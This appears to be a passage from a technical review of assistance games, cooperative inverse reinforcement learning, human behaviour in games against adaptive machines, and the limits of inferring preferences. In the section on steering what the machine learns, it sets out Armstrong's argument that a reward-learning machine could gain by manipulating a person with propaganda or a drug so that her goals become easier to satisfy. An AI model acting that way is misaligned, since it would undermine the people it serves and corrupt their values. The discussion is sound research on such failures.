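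The machine has still learned the wrong goal. Only someone with θ at exactly 0.5 would make one of each for its own sake, so the machine is now certain that she values the two equally. If it next has to choose between 60 paperclips and 55 staples, it will make the paperclips, which are worth 27.6 to her, rather than the staples, which are worth 29.7. Her later choices can't correct this mistake, because someone who values both equally might make anything. A machine that expected her to be teaching it would know only that θ lies between 0.446 and 0.554. It might also make the paperclips the first time, but it could still learn from what she did next.

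Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a larger test, in which a simulated person steered a robot around a grid and the robot then acted alone on the reward it had inferred. Over 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones. In one example, the expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching demonstration visited both good areas. The robot did best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the person's behaviour. If it assumed perfect play, many rewards predicted the same path, so the person could not show the robot which reward was hers.

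### Solving for both policies or only for the machine's

One way to solve an assistance game is to find the best pair of policies, one for the person and one for the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker cannot see part of the state. Here the decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees what both sides can see and tells the person what to do for each possible θ. The machine then needs to track only the visible state and its current beliefs about θ.

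With three actions and ten possible goals, the coordinator has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, instructions to choose from for the person alone. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person already knows everything. Their method also works with people who are not fully rational, and its solutions to larger problems still included teaching. Most earlier work dealt with about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) addresses a building game with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

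The best pair also requires the two sides to agree on it in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the person to follow her half. The office-supply game also has an equilibrium in which two paperclips mean "make staples". Someone who wants only staples would make two paperclips and get 90 staples from the machine. If she made staples herself, she would get only 2. This code is slightly wasteful, but neither side gains by being the only one to drop it.

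The two sides might instead develop a code through repeated play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives each side an efficient learning rule, and over time their total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The guarantee assumes that the person also follows her learning rule.

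The alternative is to fix a model of the person and compute only the machine's best response to it. She is then part of the machine's environment, and her actions are evidence about θ. This is also a POMDP, but the machine doesn't have to assume that she plays an equilibrium. In Fern and colleagues' model, her policy doesn't have to be optimal in any sense. The problem can still be very hard to solve exactly, so they also studied a simpler version in which the assistant offers a guess at her next step and a wrong guess does no harm. Suppose there are 16 equally likely folders and she always takes the same route to each. If the assistant always guesses the most probable next step, the step she takes after a wrong guess rules out at least half of the remaining folders, so the assistant can be wrong at most four times.

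*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), which takes its definition of a solution from Shah and colleagues, uses an especially simple model of the person. She does nothing until a certain time and then states her whole reward function. Until then, the machine's best policy is to balance pursuing what she probably wants against staying able to pursue whatever she turns out to want, which gives it a reason to avoid irreversible actions.

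The model can also include human weaknesses. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) describes someone who asks her car to take her to a vegan restaurant but can't resist a doughnut shop on the way. The car could take a detour that adds two time steps. She can override it, but she will accept the detour if avoiding it isn't worth the effort. The car starts with several hypotheses about her biases and updates them according to whether she overrides it. In simulations, such a machine steered people towards better decisions.

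*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the person knows her own reward. She learns it by trying slot machines, and the robot sees only which ones she tries. Someone who plays better alone than another person doesn't always do better with the robot's help, because the robot may learn less from her choices about what she has found.

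### Literal people and people who teach

A designer who fixes a model of the person has to decide whether to model them as teaching the machine. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two ways this choice can be wrong. The person may be teaching when the machine is literal, meaning built on the assumption that people simply pursue their goals, or may not be teaching when the machine is pragmatic, meaning built on the assumption that they are.

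*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a block-building task to show how each mistake happens. A person wants to build one of two shapes, starting from a column two blocks high. She adds a block, then the machine adds the last one. Her block can go on top of the column or beside it if she wants the taller shape, but it has to go beside the column if she wants the lower one.

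Suppose the machine starts with a 20% probability that she wants the lower shape, and she puts her block beside the column. A literal machine reasons that someone who wanted the lower shape would always do this, while someone who wanted the taller one would do it half the time. The probability of the lower shape rises to

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3,

so the machine completes the taller shape. If she puts the block on top, it also completes the taller shape. She therefore can't get the lower one whatever she does, and the same is true whenever the machine starts below 1/3.

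A pragmatic machine expects someone who wants the taller shape to put her block on top, because that leaves no doubt. It takes a block beside the column to mean the lower shape. If 20% of people want the lower shape, the machines build the right one this often:

| | Person acts literally | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal machine** | 80% | 80% |
| **Pragmatic machine** | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic machine fails with literal people who want the taller shape but happen to put their block beside the column.

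Milli and Dragan prove that the order is the same in every game with a shared payoff U. Let H₀ be the literal person and R₀ the machine's best response to her. H₁ is a teaching person, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ is the machine's best response to H₁. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first and last steps hold because each machine is a best response to the kind of person it assumes. The middle step holds because teaching helps the literal machine. A machine that takes a teacher literally therefore never does worse than one that looks for lessons in the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching.

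They then used data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved across a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours could either be safe or deduct 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. In the teaching condition, which was half of the design, participants knew that another person would learn from their route and that they would also receive the points that person earned. They often looped over safe tiles to show that the tiles were safe. Even with these participants, the pragmatic machine identified the reward slightly less often than the literal one, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic machine did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

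The literal model fitted 30% of the people in the teaching condition better than the teaching model did, which partly explains the result. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic machine's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal machine's accuracy hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the result with real people, so the participants must have departed from the model in other ways too. They were teaching another person, and people may teach a machine differently.

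Giving the pragmatic machine a model that predicted people's actions better didn't help it. Milli and Dragan show that such a model can make the machine's inferences about people's goals worse. Their example has two goals, three actions and nine records of people whose goals are known. The first model makes the recorded actions four times as probable as the second does. But by Bayes' rule, the first gives the people's true goals a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the second. The second model badly underestimates how often people with one of the goals take an action that nobody with the other goal ever takes. This makes its predictions worse but doesn't harm its inferences, because the action still reveals the goal. Its inferences are better for the one action that people with either goal might take.

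Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pragmatic machine by arguing that it gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. In the block task, everyone who wants the lower shape gets it from the pragmatic machine, even if they aren't trying to teach, and nobody gets it from the literal one. Someone who wants the taller shape can make sure of it by putting her block on top. This is compatible with Milli and Dragan's ranking, which is based on average performance. The pragmatic machine has the higher average in this task only if more than half of people teach, but a designer might accept a lower average so that people with unusual goals can still correct the machine.

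### Steering what the machine learns

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, argues in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* that a machine can gain by influencing the behaviour it learns from. Suppose it has a manipulative first action, such as propaganda or a drug, that changes what the person goes on to pursue. With I = 1 if it takes that action and 0 if not, her policy is

π_H = I × π₁ + (1 − I) × π₀,

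where π₀ is how she would act if left alone and π₁ is how she acts once manipulated. If the machine takes whatever she ends up pursuing as her goal, it can choose the goal that is easier to satisfy.

Suppose a machine can make either 90 paperclips or 40 staples, and θ is 0.1, so the person much prefers staples. The staples are worth 36 to her. If the machine first persuades her to act as though θ were 0.9, it can make 90 paperclips and count them as worth 81, even though they are worth only 9 by her original values.

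In a correctly specified assistance game, the machine would not do this. Nature draws θ before play begins and nothing the machine does can change it, so persuasion would earn 9 instead of 36. The machine also cannot expect to push its own beliefs in a convenient direction. If it now thinks there is a 10% chance that she prefers paperclips, it expects its later estimates to average 10% too, whatever it plans to do. If it knows that persuasion would change her behaviour, it will not count the changed behaviour as evidence that she prefers paperclips.

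Armstrong replies that the machine has to get this knowledge from somewhere. If it assumes that people are rational and know their goals, it cannot conclude that she was manipulated. It can still explain her behaviour by a compound reward that depends on what has happened,

R = I × R₁ + (1 − I) × R₀,

which here means that she wants staples unless someone persuades her otherwise, and paperclips if they do. A machine that believes this is updating its beliefs correctly about a fixed goal, and it will still persuade her, since 81 is more than 36.

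A designer could give compound rewards a low prior probability, but that would also count against ordinary wishes of the same form, such as wanting food only when hungry. The designer could also divide R₁ by 3. The person's behaviour after persuasion would still be optimal, but persuading her would be worth only 27, and the machine would leave her alone. Because she behaves the same way under both scales, the machine can't learn from her behaviour which one is right, so whether it manipulates her depends on the designer's prior.

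## Do people behave as equilibrium predicts?

The designer of an assistance game can replace equilibrium with a fixed model of the person. Traffic planners that solve a Nash or Stackelberg game have no such alternative, so they depend on people behaving roughly as the equilibrium predicts. Experimental results on whether people do this seem to conflict. Nash equilibrium poorly predicted the one-off choices of thousands of people in unfamiliar games, but people who spent about ten minutes with a machine that adapted to them ended up close to the predicted equilibria.

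### One choice and no feedback

The one-off choices come from *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), whose neural network predicts choices from payoffs. The experiment recorded 93,460 choices in 2,416 games (1,208 payoff tables, each seen from both sides). Each person saw both players' payoffs, picked one of two rows, and moved on to a new game and a new opponent without learning what the previous opponent had chosen. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 50 points. At the end, a computer picked one of each person's 20 games and paid one cent for each point earned in it, so choosing an action worth 10 more points raised expected pay by half a cent.

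Zhu and colleagues score each theory by its completeness. Random guessing, which predicts that half the people will choose each row, gets 0%, and the neural network gets 100%. For everything else,

completeness = (the theory's improvement over guessing) / (the network's improvement over guessing).

They measure improvement in two ways and average the results. One measure is the squared gap between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a row. The other is R², which reflects how closely the predictions rise and fall with the actual shares from game to game. For example, a level-1 model with quantal response and risk aversion has an average squared error of 0.0218, compared with 0.0875 for guessing and 0.0073 for the network. On that measure its completeness is

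(0.0875 − 0.0218) / (0.0875 − 0.0073) = 82%.

The table uses figures from the 2024 preprint. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Model | Typical error, in percentage points | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 30 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 40 | 24% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 16 | 76.5% |
| Level-1 with quantal response and risk aversion | 15 | 82% |
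| Mixture of levels, with parameters that vary by game | 10 | 97% |
| Neural network | 9 | 100% |

The journal version lowers the score for Nash equilibrium to 22% and leaves 82% and 97% unchanged. Even 22% overstates the theory's accuracy, because its typical error is larger than that of guessing. In a game with a single pure equilibrium, Nash theory predicts that everyone will choose the same row. If 70% of people do, the theory is off by 30 points, while guessing 50% is off by only 20, even though most people chose the predicted row. The theory is more accurate than guessing only when more than 75% of people choose the equilibrium action. Zhu and colleagues' preprint calculates the Nash score from R² alone, and a score that included squared error would be negative.

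The network's accuracy is a reasonable estimate of the best any model could achieve. Only about 39 people played each side of each game, so chance alone would produce a typical error of 6 or 7 percentage points. Most of the network's squared error could therefore come from sampling.

These data are much stronger evidence against perfect best responses than against correct beliefs. Quantal response equilibrium, which assumes correct beliefs, scores 76.5%, close to the 77.5% for a level-1 model with quantal response but no risk aversion. So although a level-1 player ignores the opponent's payoffs, the 82% is not good evidence that people fail to think about their opponents.

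Players' beliefs about their opponents do seem to be somewhat wrong. When Zhu and colleagues allowed for players misjudging how erratic their opponents are, quantal response equilibrium with risk aversion rose from 78% to 86%, and the corresponding level-2 model rose from 79% to 86%. In a level-2 model whose parameters varied by game, the average sensitivity to payoffs was 9.28 for a player's own choices and 1.09 for the choices she expected from her opponent. Players in that model act as if their opponents are much more careless than those opponents really are.

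### Some games are harder than others

The highest-scoring models let people's errors depend on the game. A neural network uses the eight payoffs to set the model's parameters, and the model then predicts choices with the usual quantal response formula. A level-2 model scores 94% if only the player's own sensitivity varies, but 74% if only the sensitivity she attributes to her opponent varies, which is worse than keeping both fixed. Varying both gives 96%, and also varying the mixture of reasoning levels gives 97%.

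Because a model that can choose a new λ for every game might fit anything, Zhu and colleagues recruited about 1,000 more people to play 500 new games. Models trained only on the original games predicted the new choices about as well as before, with a typical error of 9 points for the most flexible behavioural model and 41 for Nash equilibrium. The new games came from the same generator as the originals, so this result shows that the models transfer to similar games, but not how well they would predict choices in other kinds of games.

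Zhu and colleagues built a complexity index to find out what the network had learned. They listed features of each game, then used a regression that drops unhelpful ones to predict how noisy people's choices would be. Choices were much less noisy when some equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoffs. They were noisier when the player's own payoffs varied widely, when reaching a stable choice took more steps of reasoning, and when the player could win more than the opponent could.

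Another feature in the index, excess dissimilarity, measures how hard it is to trade off one action against the other. It is the average gap between the two actions' payoffs across the opponent's choices, minus the gap between their average payoffs. In the merge, Going and Yielding differ by 11 if the other car Goes and by 3 if it Yields, while their averages are −3.5 and 0.5. The excess is therefore

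(11 + 3)/2 − 4 = 3.

It would be zero if one action were better whatever the other car did. The merge also has no outcome that is best for both sides, and step-by-step reasoning never settles on an answer. By these features, the merge is a hard game. A designer who estimates λ from easy encounters could therefore overestimate how consistent drivers will be in a merge.

If the index measures difficulty, people should take longer over games with higher scores. They did, but the correlation with response time was only 0.21 in the main experiment and 0.23 in the follow-up. In the follow-up, people also rated how sure they were that they had chosen well, and the index correlated with their uncertainty at 0.24. Correlations of this size account for 4% to 6% of the variation between games. The index also explains only a third of the variation in the noise the network estimated, so much of what makes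 a game hard is still unexplained.

### Playing against a machine that adapts

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three experiments with 20 different people in each. Participants moved a cursor left or right, which set a number h between −1 and 1. A machine set another number, m, which they could not see. A bar on the screen grew and shrank with the participant's cost, and the only instruction was to keep it as small as possible. The costs were

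c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125 for the person, and
c_M = ½m² + h² − hm for the machine.

Chasnov and colleagues chose these formulas so that different solution concepts would predict different outcomes.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
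| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly adjusted its number to reduce its own cost:

new m = m − α × (m − h).

With α = 0 the machine stayed at −0.2, its Nash equilibrium action, and with α = 1 it immediately copied the person's number. Each person faced seven values of α, twice each, for 40 seconds at a time. As α increased, the typical outcome moved from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader. At the slowest setting, the choices differed significantly from the Stackelberg prediction but not from the Nash prediction. At the fastest setting, they differed significantly from the Nash prediction but not from the Stackelberg prediction.

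If m stays at −0.2, the person's cost is lowest at h = −0.2. If the machine copies her, her cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2.

In the second experiment, the machine set m by a rule, m = Lh + ℓ. It ran pairs of 20-second trials in which only the constant ℓ differed, and measured how far the person's choice moved for each unit that its own choice moved. Calling this ratio r, it then used the slope that would minimise its own cost if the person kept responding that way:

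new L = (1 − 2r) / (1 − r).

The machine started by assuming r = 0, which gives L = 1. Against that rule, a person who minimises her cost has r = −0.2, so the machine raises L to 1.17. She then responds more strongly, and the machine raises L again. In theory, the process ends with L at about 1.35 and r at about −0.54. At that point, each side's belief about how the other reacts is correct, and each is doing the best it can given that belief. Economists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium.

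After ten rounds, the machine's slopes had moved significantly towards this equilibrium, but the change in the actions was not statistically significant. Part of the reason may be that the two predictions for h are only 0.076 apart, about 4% of the width of the browser window, compared with 20% in the first experiment.

In the third experiment, the machine tried two slightly different slopes in each pair of trials, measured its own cost under both, and moved the slope in the direction that lowered it. It never estimated what the person wanted. If m = (5/11)h, the person's cost is lowest at h = 0, which makes m zero too and gives the machine its best possible outcome. The machine could therefore steer the person to that outcome while she was still making her best response, and this steering raised her cost.

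People's actions moved significantly from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards the machine's optimum. The final slopes of the machine's rule differed significantly from both their starting value of 1 and the theoretical prediction of 5/11. The machine's final cost did not differ significantly from zero, so it got most of the benefit without reaching the predicted slope.

These tests can miss sizeable differences. With 20 people, the average choice can be almost half a standard deviation from the predicted value before a standard two-sided test detects it. The significant movements between equilibria are therefore better evidence than the failures to find a difference at the end.

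### Reaching equilibrium by trial and error

Zhu and colleagues' participants had to work out what an opponent would do, whereas Chasnov and colleagues' participants only had to find the cursor position with the smallest bar. They did not need to know the machine's number or its costs, or even that they were playing a game. The machine's rule determined which equilibrium corresponded to the smallest bar, so these experiments support the assumption that people can find a best response to a fixed rule. They provide much less evidence that people reach an equilibrium by reasoning.

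How people searched still mattered. Chasnov and colleagues point out that if people had also followed the slope of their own cost while treating the machine's number as fixed, changing the machine's speed would not have changed where play could settle. Because it did, people must have been taking the machine's reaction into account.

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) simulated a simple way to do this. The simulated person tries a small step in one direction, waits while the machine adjusts several times, does the same in the opposite direction, and then moves in the direction that gave the lower cost. If the machine adapts slowly, it has hardly moved by the time the person compares the costs, so play settles at the Nash equilibrium. If it adapts quickly, the costs being compared include its reaction, so play settles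 at the Stackelberg equilibrium. The simulation reproduced the shift seen in people.

Isa and colleagues also changed what people could see. One group of 30 saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. Another 30 saw a grid of shaded dots around the cursor, showing the cost of each nearby position if the machine's action stayed the same. Both groups' typical choices moved from near the Nash equilibrium to near the Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine adapted faster, but the group that saw the dots stayed closer to Nash.

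This makes sense because the dots are based on the same assumption as Nash equilibrium, that the other side keeps its action fixed. Following them leads to the Nash equilibrium even when a person could do better by watching how the machine reacts. At a moderate speed of adaptation, people had higher costs with the dots than without them, so more information did not always help. The comparison is between the typical choices of two groups of different people, but it suggests that a designer can affect which equilibrium people reach by changing the display.

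### Do feedback and simplicity explain the difference?

One explanation for the conflicting results is that people approach equilibrium when they get feedback, can try again, and are shown a simple cost. Differences in pay are unlikely to explain the conflict. Both teams recruited people online for sessions of about 10 to 14 minutes and gave them a base payment of $2. Zhu and colleagues added a bonus for good choices, while Chasnov and colleagues paid the same amount regardless of the bar's size.

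Some parts of the explanation have direct support. Chasnov and colleagues varied the machine's speed for the same people, and Isa and colleagues varied the display. Zhu and colleagues' index links simpler payoffs to more consistent choices, though only within games that gave no feedback. But neither Zhu's team nor Chasnov's compared the same game with and without feedback, so the claim that feedback made the difference is an inference from two very different experiments. Zhu's had two actions and a human opponent, while Chasnov's had a continuous range of actions and a programmed opponent.

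Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, show that people can reach equilibrium without a programmed opponent. They turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into physical tasks in which players competed for control while trying to minimise effort. Pairs of people mostly reached Nash solutions, but individuals who played both sides, using both hands, found the better, cooperative solution. This suggests that pairs reached the Nash solution because their interests conflicted.

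People can also settle into a stable pattern with a robot that physically assists them. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* presents a robot that estimates a person's cost function while helping them move their wrist. In an experiment with 20 people, the estimate for a representative participant levelled off after about 20 seconds, which the paper describes as an "apparent" Nash equilibrium. Because the estimate depends on the paper's model of the person, its stability is stronger evidence that the person's behaviour had settled than that it had reached a true equilibrium.

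Repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough to bring people to equilibrium. Selten and Chmura's students and Nekipelov and colleagues' advertisers all had plenty of practice, yet Nash equilibrium describes neither group well. The type of equilibrium may matter. Selten and Chmura used games with only a mixed equilibrium, where both actions earn the same, so a player who chooses them in the wrong proportions loses nothing as long as the opponent doesn't react. In Chasnov and colleagues' game, by contrast, every move away from the best position enlarged the bar that players were trying to keep small.

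The difference in results also depends on how the researchers measured behaviour. Suppose people in the cursor task choose by quantal response, with probability proportional to exp(−λ × cost). Because the cost is quadratic, their choices form a bell curve centred on the best response. Apart from a small effect at the edges of the screen, the median is the same whether λ is large or small. Chasnov and colleagues based their main comparisons on the median action in each trial, which removes most of the noise in people's choices.

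The same kind of noise can't cancel out in a game with two actions. If someone chooses the worse action 30% of the time, Zhu and colleagues count the full 30% against Nash equilibrium. Both experiments are therefore compatible with people responding to their incentives, but imprecisely. To distinguish this from exact best responses, a test would have to measure how widely people's choices spread around the equilibrium as well as where they are centred.

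### What this means for a merge

A merging driver resembles the participants in both experiments in some ways. She can see the other car move and respond to it, as people responded to the changing bar. But she has only a few seconds, she isn't shown her cost, and she can't test how bad a collision would be. She may have merged thousands of times before, which gives her a kind of feedback that Zhu and colleagues' participants lacked. Most of that experience will have been with human drivers, though, and a habit that works well with them may be a poor response to a machine.

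The people who met Sagheb and colleagues' car 36 times gave way less often by the end. If they had learned that the car would avoid them, they were improving their own outcomes through experience, as in the cursor task. But they were also moving away from the behaviour predicted by a planner that assumes the driver will always follow. So even if people learn to respond well to a machine, they may not take the role its designer gave them.

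Recorded driving could provide a more direct test, but the researcher can no longer set the payoffs. Comparing solution concepts then also requires estimating what drivers want, and a flexible model of their preferences can make a wrong concept fit the data. Tian and colleagues' test on recorded traffic compared their safety monitor with a conventional one that assumes no equilibrium, so it doesn't show which equilibrium drivers play, if any.

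Both quantal response (with λ = 0.077) and a mixed Nash equilibrium can fit the 70% yielding rate. To tell them apart, a researcher needs records in which the stakes differ. Suppose some of the drivers are motorcyclists who would lose 20. With the same λ, quantal response predicts that 83% of them will yield. The mixed equilibrium still predicts 70%, because the driver's own losses don't affect it. The comparison would work only if motorcyclists and car drivers were otherwise alike, but people who choose to ride motorcycles may be more willing to take risks.

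## Can people's true preferences be recovered?

Suppose a researcher has established that drivers choose by quantal response. A yielding rate of 70% still doesn't tell him how much they mind a crash. Under the logit rule, the odds that a driver Yields are exp(λ × gap), where the gap is how much more utility she gets from Yielding than from Going once the machine has Gone. The record therefore fixes only the product,

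λ × gap = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85.

A careless driver who dreads a crash could have a gap of 11 and a λ of 0.077, while a careful driver who barely minds one could have a gap of 0.85 and a λ of 1. Both Yield 70% of the time, so we could not distinguish them even after observing a million more merges of the same kind. A preference is identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely under the assumptions made. Here the data determine only the product of the gap and λ, so the gap is not identifiable.

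A machine that only has to forecast the next identical merge can ignore the problem. The problem matters if the machine has to weigh the driver's fear of a crash against its passenger's delay, because the gap is 13 times as large in one case as in the other. It also matters if the stakes change, because a new 5-point fine for Going in front of a merging car would raise the careless driver's yielding rate to 77% and the careful driver's to 99.7%.

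### What stays hidden when the model is right

Even if the analyst knows λ, has unlimited data and is right that people are Boltzmann-rational, some differences between reward functions have no effect on behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022) describe two kinds in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

One is potential shaping. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by

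γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over a long trip, the discounted changes cancel until only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on where the driver started. Every plan she could follow gets better or worse by the same amount, so she has no reason to act differently.

The other kind moves reward between the possible results of a single action. Suppose a driver who brakes on a wet road skids half the time. She might lose 4 units of reward if she skids and nothing if she doesn't, or she might lose 2 whether or not she skids because she dislikes braking. Her average loss is 2 in both cases, so she behaves the same. But if she fits better tyres and skids only 10% of the time, her average loss from braking falls to 0.4 in the first case and stays at 2 in the second.

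Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only in these two ways and in scale. An analyst with the right model therefore learns how the driver ranks everything she could do in the environment where he observed her. But that ranking may not carry over to a new environment, as the tyre example shows. Unless the analyst restricts the form of the reward or observes people in several environments, this weakens the argument that knowing people's preferences lets him predict their behaviour under new rules.

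A wrong value of λ multiplies all of a person's inferred rewards by the same number, so it does little harm when the analyst ranks her options. It does more harm when he compares people, because if he assumes that everyone has the same λ, he will conclude that consistent people care more than erratic ones.

### Any wish can explain any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider what an analyst could learn about people's preferences without knowing the process that turns those preferences into actions. They call this process the planner, p, and write a person's behaviour as p(R), the policy that the planner produces from the reward R. Even an analyst who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could not work out R, because for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that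 behaviour from that reward.

Three different accounts of a driver who always gives way to merging cars predict exactly the same actions. She may want to avoid a crash and be good at choosing. She may want a crash and always pick the action that is worst by her own standards. Or she may want nothing and give way from habit.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The explanation based on habit adds almost nothing to the behaviour, so it is among the simplest. The explanation that the driver wants to crash is about as simple as the sensible one, since putting minus signs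 in front of both the planner and the reward turns either explanation into the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the account based on habit, because it has to include all of a person's biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify the size of each effect. It would also have to define what counts as a mistake, but cultures disagree about that, and individuals change their minds. The results about simplicity depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest program.

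A machine that has to act without knowing the reward could incur a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, for any policy the machine follows, its shortfall under some reward is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

They conclude that the analyst needs what they call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about people's wishes or rationality that observation alone cannot provide. People judge one another's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Quantal response with a positive λ is one such assumption, since it rules out the driver who wants to crash but always avoids it. An analyst who accepts it can make progress, but the assumption will be at least slightly wrong.

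### When the model is slightly wrong

Statisticians call a model misspecified if its assumptions are false in some respect. All the standard models of behaviour are misspecified for people, and Skalse and Abate cite work that detected differences between human data and data generated from those models. They prove that a behavioural model is robust to a departure from its assumptions only if the person still acts as the model would predict for some equivalent reward. A wrong λ meets this condition if the analyst cares only about how the person ranks her options. The condition fails for a driver who wrongly expects the machine to brake, because the analyst will conclude that she doesn't mind the risk.

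This result treats two rewards as either equivalent or different, so it does not separate small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. They do not simply subtract one reward's payoffs from the other's, because doubling all of a driver's payoffs would change the numbers a lot but leave her ranking the same, while a tiny change to payoffs near zero could reverse it. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

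For example, suppose a driver slightly prefers Yielding and would Yield 51% of the time under the model, but a habit of following the car ahead reduces this to 49%. The analyst infers that she prefers Going. On Skalse and Abate's scale, the inferred reward is at distance 1 from the true one, although her behaviour differed from the model by only two percentage points. But a large error on this scale is not always a large loss to the person. This driver is nearly indifferent, so she loses very little if a machine acts on the wrong inference. If the same habit reduced a yielding rate of 70% to 68%, the estimate of λ × gap would fall only from 0.85 to 0.75, and the analyst would still infer that she prefers Yielding.

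Other errors can be serious even when the person has strong preferences. Skalse and Abate, citing Freedman and colleagues, report that the results can be catastrophic when an analyst is wrong about which options a person had. Suppose a driver stays behind a slow car because a lorry is blocking the next lane. If the analyst's sensors miss the lorry, he may conclude that she dislikes overtaking, and more records from the same stretch of road would make him more confident.

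### Learning from mistakes

If a driver always takes her best action, the analyst learns which action she prefers but not by how much. If she sometimes errs, how often she errs also shows how close the actions are in value to her. Wu and colleagues call this the blessing of bounded rationality. In their example, a leader moves first and the follower has one action that is always slightly worse for him. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

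| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays X** | 0.9, 1 | 100, 0.9 |
| **Leader plays Y** | 1.1, 1 | −99, 0.9 |

A perfectly rational follower always plays A, so the leader should play Y and can never find out how much worse B is for him. With λ = 8, a typical value in Wu and colleagues' simulations, the follower plays B 31% of the time. The leader can then calculate the gap between his payoffs from A and B as ln(0.69/0.31)/8 = 0.1. She also has a good reason to want to know it, since Y now earns her −29.9 on average and X earns her 31.6.

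Wu and colleagues prove that if the leader can see the follower's exact probabilities, she needs only one set of them for each of her own actions. This is enough to recover his utilities, apart from constants that don't affect his choices, however many actions he has. In practice she sees one choice at a time. The number of choices she needs is then proportional to

m × log(mn/δ) / (ρ × ε²),

where m and n are the numbers of actions open to the leader and the follower, ε/λ is the error she will accept, δ is the chance that she misses that target, and ρ is the smallest probability with which the follower takes any action. For perfectly rational followers, the corresponding methods can need a number of observations that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

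Because of the ρ in the formula, the analyst needs many observations to learn about rare actions. A driver with a gap of 11 and a λ of 1 will Go in front of the machine about once in 60,000 merges. After 100 merges the analyst will almost certainly have seen her Yield every time, so he can conclude only that the gap is large. If her λ is 0.077, he will see her Go about 30 times in 100 merges and can estimate that λ × gap is between roughly 0.4 and 1.3.

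But the leader in these results already knows λ, so she never has to separate it from the gap. Wu and colleagues justify this assumption by citing experiments that have estimated λ for people. When utilities run from 0 to 1, those estimates range from 4 to 16. An analyst who uses 4 when the truth is 16 will infer gaps four times too large. They also tested their method only on simulated followers, because they could not get the human data they wanted. Some of the tests used ten million choices.

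A leader can learn faster by choosing actions that make the follower's response more informative. Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, give a robot a short list of hypotheses about what the other side wants. For each hypothesis, the robot predicts how the follower would move in response to a planned path. It then chooses the path that maximises

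the smallest value, over all pairs of hypotheses i and j, of Σ_t ‖ξ_t^i − ξ_t^j‖²,

where ξ_t^i is the follower's expected position at time t under hypothesis i. The full formula gives more weight to a difference when both predictions are precise. After watching the follower, the robot updates the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule. In simulations, it became confident of the right hypothesis faster than a robot that moved at random. The method requires the right hypothesis to be on the list.

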